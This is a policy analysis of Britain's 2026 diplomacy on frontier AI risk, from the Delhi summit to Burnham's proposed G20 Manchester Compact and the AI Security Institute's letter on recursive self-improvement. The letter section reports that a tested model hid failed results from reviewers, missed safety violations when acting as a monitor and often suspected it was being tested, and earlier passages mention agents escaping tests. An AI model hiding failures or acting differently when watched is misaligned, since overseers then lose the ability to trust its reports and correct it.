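In February 2026 India hosted the fourth in the series of summits that Britain had begun at Bletchley Park. More than 80 countries endorsed the closing declaration, in which they called for "secure, trustworthy and robust" AI but did not mention catastrophic risk or loss of control. By September a new British prime minister, Andy Burnham, was trying to get governments to discuss both subjects again, this time through the G20.

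### Delhi

The Indian government called its meeting the AI Impact Summit and gave most of the programme to development, including poorer countries' access to computing power and data. The initiatives in the summit's declaration were voluntary. The United States, China and Britain all endorsed the declaration, although Britain had not signed the Paris statement a year earlier.

Britain's decision to sign the Delhi text fits poorly with the reasons ministers gave in 2025 for not signing the Paris statement. They had said that the Paris statement was unclear about global governance and too weak on national security, but the Delhi text was hardly better on either point. The most obvious difference was that the United States also signed this time. Ministers may also have wanted to avoid a second refusal or a quarrel with India.

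The United States still opposed international rules on AI. Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science adviser, led the American delegation and told the summit that "we totally reject global governance of AI". He could still endorse the declaration because it placed no demands on American companies.

David Lammy, then deputy prime minister, and Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, represented Britain and spoke largely about growth, jobs and public services. Their main safety announcement was new money for the Alignment Project, with OpenAI and Microsoft among the contributors. Britain was still funding research on loss of control, but it had not got the subject into the text that governments signed.

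### Burnham thinks again

Burnham became prime minister on 20 July 2026, a few weeks after leaving office as mayor of Manchester. He inherited an institute with an international reputation, an unkept promise to legislate, and a series of summits that had shifted to other subjects. In September he told reporters that warnings from people who understood AI had made him think again, though he did not want to become a "doom-monger" (Stanciuc (2026), in *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*).

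Such warnings had reached Parliament. Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, had said the chance that AI could threaten humanity's survival within ten years was greater than 10 per cent. The Financial Times had reported that Anthropic was withholding its latest model from the Institute, and Ed Davey, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Burnham about it in the Commons. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*. *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI*, published in The House soon after Burnham took office, called for much more from him, arguing that Britain had to prepare for the possibility that even the developers could not reliably control their systems.

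Sunak had also turned to AI safety within weeks of public warnings from people in the industry. Burnham had more evidence to act on, because AI agents had by then escaped from tests and attacked real organisations. AI had also grown as an issue since July, at a speed he later called "unbelievable", and this gave him a political reason to act whether or not he believed the warnings.

### The "honest broker"

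Burnham set out his plan in his first speech to the UN General Assembly, on 22 September. He said Britain would put AI at the centre of its G20 presidency in 2027 and act as an "honest broker" between governments. The aim was "a single set of global principles and standards" for frontier AI, according to Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*.

His main argument for giving Britain this role was its relationships with other countries. He called it America's closest ally and cited its deep ties with the EU and its work with China, India and Brazil. He also cited its seat on the Security Council and its membership of the Commonwealth and the CPTPP, a trade pact of mostly Pacific countries. Before the speech, he had told reporters that the Institute's expertise would also help.

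Burnham opened with Brexit, telling the Assembly that "It is now 10 years since Brexit" and that the disruption had given his country "a unique perspective" (Burnham (2026), in *PM speech at UNGA*). Conservative ministers in 2021 and 2023 had described leaving the EU as an opportunity to set the direction of digital rules worldwide. Burnham treated it as a shock from which Britain was recovering. ABC News' *Andy Burnham seeks common ground with Trump at the UN* (2026) reported that he had suggested Brexit was a wrong turn, fuelled by misinformation. Yet he reached much the same conclusion as the Conservatives, that Britain should lead on AI. Since governments with opposite views of Brexit have both wanted this role, the ambition probably comes from something more basic than either party's account of Brexit.

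He also said the common standards should ensure the "transparency and access we need". The Institute depends most on access to new models, which it cannot demand. An international standard requiring developers to open their models to outside testers would serve Britain's interest as well as everyone's safety. Meanwhile, British officials were telling companies that they expected full visibility of new models, and threatening to legislate if they did not get it.

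In the same speech Burnham announced "a new AI defence partnership with the United States" to protect critical national infrastructure. *'Rise to this moment'* (Stan, 2026) noted that he gave no further details. The partnership makes sense as defence policy, since American companies build many of the best tools for finding and repairing weaknesses in software. But it weakens Britain's claim to be an honest broker. CSIS had argued after Bletchley that Britain was too close to Washington to be an independent arbiter, and Burnham was now proposing closer ties while offering to mediate between the United States and other countries.

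Hours before Burnham spoke, Trump told the same assembly that the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme of control". He called the technology "super intelligence" and said, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in." The two men held their first meeting that day. Burnham had planned to assure Trump that Britain would take a measured approach. He pointed out that Trump had accepted some of the risks of AI, even while calling warnings about human extinction a "HOAX".

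### The call Britain did not sign

On 21 September, the day before both speeches, Finland's president, Alexander Stubb, and Norway's prime minister, Jonas Gahr Støre, published their own appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). The signatories wrote that capable AI systems had recently been "circumventing testing safeguards" and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026), they asked for mandatory safety testing, shared incident reporting and perhaps a UN-backed institution to oversee frontier models.

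Twenty-two leaders from 20 countries had joined the call by its launch. A day later Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 countries and the European Commission. By 25 September, 26 countries had joined, but not the United States or China, according to Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026). Germany, Canada and Ireland were among the 26. Ireland's nominee to Bengio's panel had complained in 2024 that the interim report was too negative, so Ireland's signature is a sign of how far opinion had moved.

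The Nordic call is better evidence than attendance at any of the summits that concern about frontier AI had spread. Two governments raised the subject on their own initiative, and more than 20 others asked for compulsory tests, which Britain does not require. No other state took the lead when Hague's campaign against sexual violence in war faltered, but two did so on frontier AI while Britain was still preparing its own proposal.

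It is unclear how much of this Britain can take credit for. Outside testing of models before release was the main practical idea of the Bletchley summit, and both Canada and Germany had joined the statement on such testing. But the signatories referred to recent incidents, which would have alarmed them even if Britain had never held a summit. Finland and Norway are also experienced in this kind of diplomacy, as Ingebritsen's work on Nordic norm entrepreneurs showed.

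Britain did not sign. Darren Jones, a former Cabinet minister, called the signatories Britain's "natural allies" and said Burnham should have joined them. He thought ministers wanted to stay "in lock step" with Washington partly because the Institute had special access to American models. He suggested that Britain sign and then offer to broker an agreement with the United States on how to apply the proposal.

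One argument for staying out is that a mediator who has already signed one side's text may find it harder to bring in the other. The text also raised the possibility of an international body, which Trump was certain to oppose, and Britain would have been calling for mandatory testing abroad while ministers resisted it at home. Burnham responded that his G20 plan would "bring together welcome initiatives from others", including Norway's. But Jones's explanation is hard to dismiss, because that same month the White House had shown how easily it could interrupt the Institute's access.

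### The letter of 29 November

Two months later the Institute gave Burnham its own warning. De Zoete and Burnikell (2026) wrote the four-page *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* as the Institute's directors. The letter is about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems with little or no human help.

The directors' evidence that this was getting closer came partly from the companies. OpenAI priced the computing its research agents used in September at about twice what it paid its researchers, not counting shares. At Anthropic, AI led 26 per cent of research and development work in August, up from under 1 per cent in February (Faisal (2026), in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*). OpenAI's figure shows how heavily the company relies on its agents, but not how much they speed up research. Anthropic's is closer to the directors'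 concern because it describes who leads the work, though people still led about three-quarters of it.

The directors also wrote that there were "no known methods for ensuring" that a model consistently does what its developers intend. They said current techniques had "significant limitations" and that there was "no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems" (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

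They supported this with the Institute's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI had released earlier that month. The model hid failed results from reviewers. When the testers used it to review transcripts containing known safety violations, it missed the violations in 19 per cent of cases, and in 51 per cent when it could also read the chain of thought, the working that a model writes out before it answers. It suspected that someone was testing it in 85 per cent of runs.

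The results for reviewing matter most to the argument. If AI does more of the research, people will not be able to read everything it produces, and companies will rely on other AI systems to check the work. A reviewer that misses about a fifth of known violations is a weak safeguard, and it is worse if it misses more when it has more to read, because it may be accepting the other system's account of its own conduct. The 85 per cent figure is a separate problem because a model that suspects a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, which would make even good results less reassuring.

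From these two lines of evidence, the directors concluded that AI systems could take over more of AI development and speed it up, while people became less able to monitor those systems. Overall, they said they "believe, though remain highly uncertain", that on the current course AI's capabilities could outrun people's ability to oversee and control them, possibly causing serious harm.

That sentence contains no probability or date, and it is conditional on the current course, which companies and governments could change. Even if every figure is right, research might slow down for reasons that AI cannot remove, such as a shortage of chips or the time that large training runs take. Safety research might also speed up if AI does more of it. The directors' uncertainty allows for both possibilities. Still, this was a much stronger statement than the Institute had made a year earlier, when it reported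 growing abilities but had seen no model try, unprompted, to copy itself or hide its skills.

Burnham was less cautious when he presented the letter to MPs. He quoted the directors' sentence in full, including the uncertainty, but then said "we're at the tipping point", beyond which AI could start to do serious harm. His office had asked the Institute to publish the letter that afternoon, so the letter was both evidence and part of a campaign. There is no sign that ministers wrote its findings, and its use in a campaign does not make them wrong. But foreign governments will know that the Institute belongs to the government whose diplomacy it was supporting. Bengio's report avoids some of this problem because people from many countries write and review it.

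### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November Burnham told the Liaison Committee, made up of the chairs of the Commons select committees, that nations should agree that humans must always keep control of AI systems. He called his proposed agreement the Manchester Compact. According to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), G20 leaders would sign it at their November 2027 summit, which Britain is to host in Manchester.

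The Prime Minister's Office published four "guardrails" as the basis for it. They are short, and each leaves important terms open.

| Guardrail | What Burnham wants | What he has not yet defined |
|---|---|---|
| Control | AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in | How a developer would show this, and whether it applies to AI used only inside a company |
| Transparency | Governments and the public learn of the risks, and developers report incidents quickly | What counts as an incident, who receives the report and how soon |
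| Independent verification | Outside experts can check how developers manage the risks | Who chooses the experts, what they may see and what follows a bad result |
| AI for good | AI serves science and medicine, and stays out of the hands of "bad actors" | Who the bad actors are, and whether the rule limits models that anyone can download |

Burnham announced that in the coming weeks the Institute would publish details of new international standards, for discussion before the G20 meeting in Miami on 14 and 15 December. It would also offer its expertise to other countries and evaluate models for companies that wanted an independent check. Burnham would chair a new Cabinet committee on AI, responsible for pursuing the technology's benefits and managing its dangers.

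A committee chaired by the prime minister is a better sign of priority than a speech, because it gives him a regular way to settle disputes between ministers. But the committee's effect on safety will depend on how it chooses between growth and caution when they conflict, and its remit does not settle that.

Burnham had prepared the announcement with the companies as well as the Institute. Two days before the hearing, he asked Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind what they were seeing in their own research and what governments should do. He planned to call Sam Altman of OpenAI next. Sunak had met the heads of the same three companies in Downing Street in May 2023. The developers' knowledge is hard to replace, but a government that learns about the danger from them has to be careful not to let them also decide how it should respond.

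He also connected the campaign to a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, which had forced some services offline. He told MPs that the attackers had used AI tools, and that there had been more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. His office was a little more cautious, saying that the speed and nature of the attack suggested the attackers had used AI and that investigations were continuing. The attack was a good reason to improve cyber defences, but weaker support for the letter. Criminals or foreign states using AI is misuse, whereas the Institute's directors were mainly worried about systems that people could no longer control, and rules that work for one problem may do little about the other.

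### What the guardrails would require

The guardrail on control is the most ambitious and the most difficult. Burnham wants governments to agree that AI must do what people want, but a day earlier the Institute's directors had told him that nobody knew how to ensure this. If he means the guardrail literally, developers could not show that they met it, and a government that enforced it would have to stop them from building more capable models until they could. Developers can say they already meet the guardrail if he means only that they should try.

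Burnham could make the guardrail workable by specifying actions instead of outcomes. Governments might agree, for example, that a developer must be able to shut down any agent it runs, or that a person must approve certain changes to a model's training. Compliance with such rules could be tested now. The Institute could put some of these tests into its standards, which would help negotiators more than restating the principle more forcefully.

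The guardrails also set no limit on recursive self-improvement, the danger that prompted them. The Straits Times reported separately that Amodei had outlined a plan for a "speed limit" on AI improving itself. Such a limit would raise hard questions, including how to measure the speed and who would enforce the limit against a competitor, but it would address the process the directors described. Rules about releases and incidents, by contrast, might not apply until a company had used a dangerous model in its own research for months.

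Reporting and outside checks would be easier to agree on because they are less demanding. California and the EU already require developers to report serious incidents, and New York will do so from January 2027, so negotiators could start from existing laws. Even a G20 standard that only specified where members should send reports of an escaped agent would fill a gap, because incidents cross borders.

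### How the G20 would decide

The G20 consists of 19 countries, the EU and the African Union (B.T.'s *Storbritannien vil lede an i udviklingen af AI-standarder* (2026)). It has no charter, and the country holding the presidency runs the year's meetings and drafts the texts. Members normally adopt declarations by consensus, so a single government can block or dilute one, and the declarations are not legally binding. The presidency therefore lets Britain control the agenda but not what members agree to.

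Fifteen of the G20's 19 member countries signed the Bletchley Declaration, as did the EU. Argentina, Mexico, Russia and South Africa did not, though Mexico later joined the ministers' statement in Seoul. Britain therefore begins with a large majority that has already accepted, at least on paper, that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

Russia is a new difficulty because Britain, which did not invite it to Bletchley, cannot leave it out of the G20. In the same speech in which he offered to be an honest broker, Burnham accused Russian agencies of spreading lies, forging the branding of 28 British organisations and trying to interfere in the 2019 general election. He may well have been right to say so, but he will need Russia to agree to, or at least not object to, a compact that keeps AI away from "bad actors".

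The American position is the main obstacle. In September Trump wrote on social media that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. Two months later Burnham used the same word for his four principles. The American counterpart of Britain's institute, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, receives about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of the British budget. Because the US government spends so little on testing, it is unlikely to want strict international standards for it.

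Agreement with Trump is still possible if the compact is loose enough. At the UN he rejected a scheme of global control. He would have less to object to in a text that had each government apply the guardrails through its own agencies, with no new international body, and American officials signed the Delhi declaration on similar terms. This makes Britain's decision not to join the Nordic call look more sensible. The danger is that Britain would get the American signature as India did, by requiring nothing in the text.

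The other members could also go ahead without the United States. In November 2025, G20 leaders in Johannesburg adopted a declaration even though the United States had boycotted the summit. But most of the leading frontier AI developers are based there, so a compact on frontier AI without the United States would be much less useful than a declaration on debt or climate without it.

China's attitude is harder to judge. It signed at Bletchley, Paris and Delhi but joined neither the Seoul texts nor the Nordic call. It has consistently argued that developing countries should have more say and that developers should release their models openly. In 2025 it proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, based in Shanghai. Chinese officials might welcome a G20 process that includes Brazil, India and the African Union. They would probably resist a rule that outside experts must inspect Chinese models,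 or one that treats open release as a danger. Burnham claims "a strong dialogue" with Beijing, but China and the United States can deal with each other directly. President Xi Jinping made a state visit to Washington in the week of Burnham's speech, and the two governments were already arguing about AI.

### Doubts at home and abroad

Many of Burnham's critics in Britain share his aim but want him to go further or faster. Davey has called for a global treaty to pause work on superintelligent AI and for a new international safety agency. Jones wanted Britain beside Norway and Finland. They think the compact will take too long and its guardrails are too modest. Burnham has conceded that the world cannot wait for the leaders' summit in November 2027.

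Other observers doubt that Burnham will keep to the plan. Barker (2026) wrote in *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?* that "his timeline could shift dramatically", judging by his first four months in office. Because the campaign depends so much on one prime minister's attention, it has the same weakness that Lawrinson found in Hague's.

Abroad, the letter attracted more notice than the guardrails. In Denmark, Fischer-Nielsen (2026), in *De ved mest om AI-sikkerhed i verden*, described it as an ominous message from people of some standing that had raised eyebrows around the world. His newspaper also noted that the British government had so far pursued a more lenient AI policy than the rest of Europe. This comparison could hurt Britain most in the negotiations, because the EU, which will take part in its own right, already has legal powers over the most capable models and can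 ask why it should treat voluntary principles from London as progress.

### Bletchley and Manchester

| | Bletchley, 2023 | Proposed compact, 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 28 countries and the EU, all invited by Britain | 19 countries, the EU and the African Union |
| Main statement | Frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm | Humans must always keep control of AI |
| Asked of developers | Testing and openness, as they see fit | Incident reports and independent checks |
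| American government | Supportive, with a larger programme of its own | Opposed to global control |
| Britain's technical resources | A taskforce five months old under its new chair | More than 100 technical staff and three years of tests |
| Time to prepare | Under five months | About 14 months from Burnham's speech |

The G20 has fewer member countries than signed the Bletchley Declaration, but through the EU and the African Union it represents about half the members of the UN. The African Union's signature would not commit each of its members, just as the EU's did not in 2023. Its seat still gives Africa broader representation than it had at Bletchley, where only three African countries were present.

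The proposal's content is an advance on Bletchley, where Britain asked governments to recognise a danger. Britain now wants them to agree on how developers should behave, and an outsider could check compliance with at least two of the four guardrails once someone had defined the terms. Loss of control, an obscure phrase in the Bletchley text, is now central to the campaign.

Britain has gained leverage because the Institute can now supply evidence that few other governments could produce, including unwelcome findings about a named American model. But it has also lost some because it no longer has the friendly American administration of 2023, which wanted something to announce. The current president opposes the enterprise, and his officials have already interrupted the Institute's access once. Burnham could use Britain's market, or the reserve powers in the cybersecurity bill, to put pressure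 on companies. But he has told other governments that he wants to be a broker, and he may lose one side's trust if he threatens its companies.

Time is the other constraint, because AI is advancing quickly. The share of Anthropic's research led by AI rose from under 1 per cent to 26 per cent in the six months to August, and G20 leaders are not due to sign the compact until 15 months after that. Still, a year of negotiation ought to help Britain obtain a more precise text than the vague one it got at Bletchley, which it prepared in a hurry.
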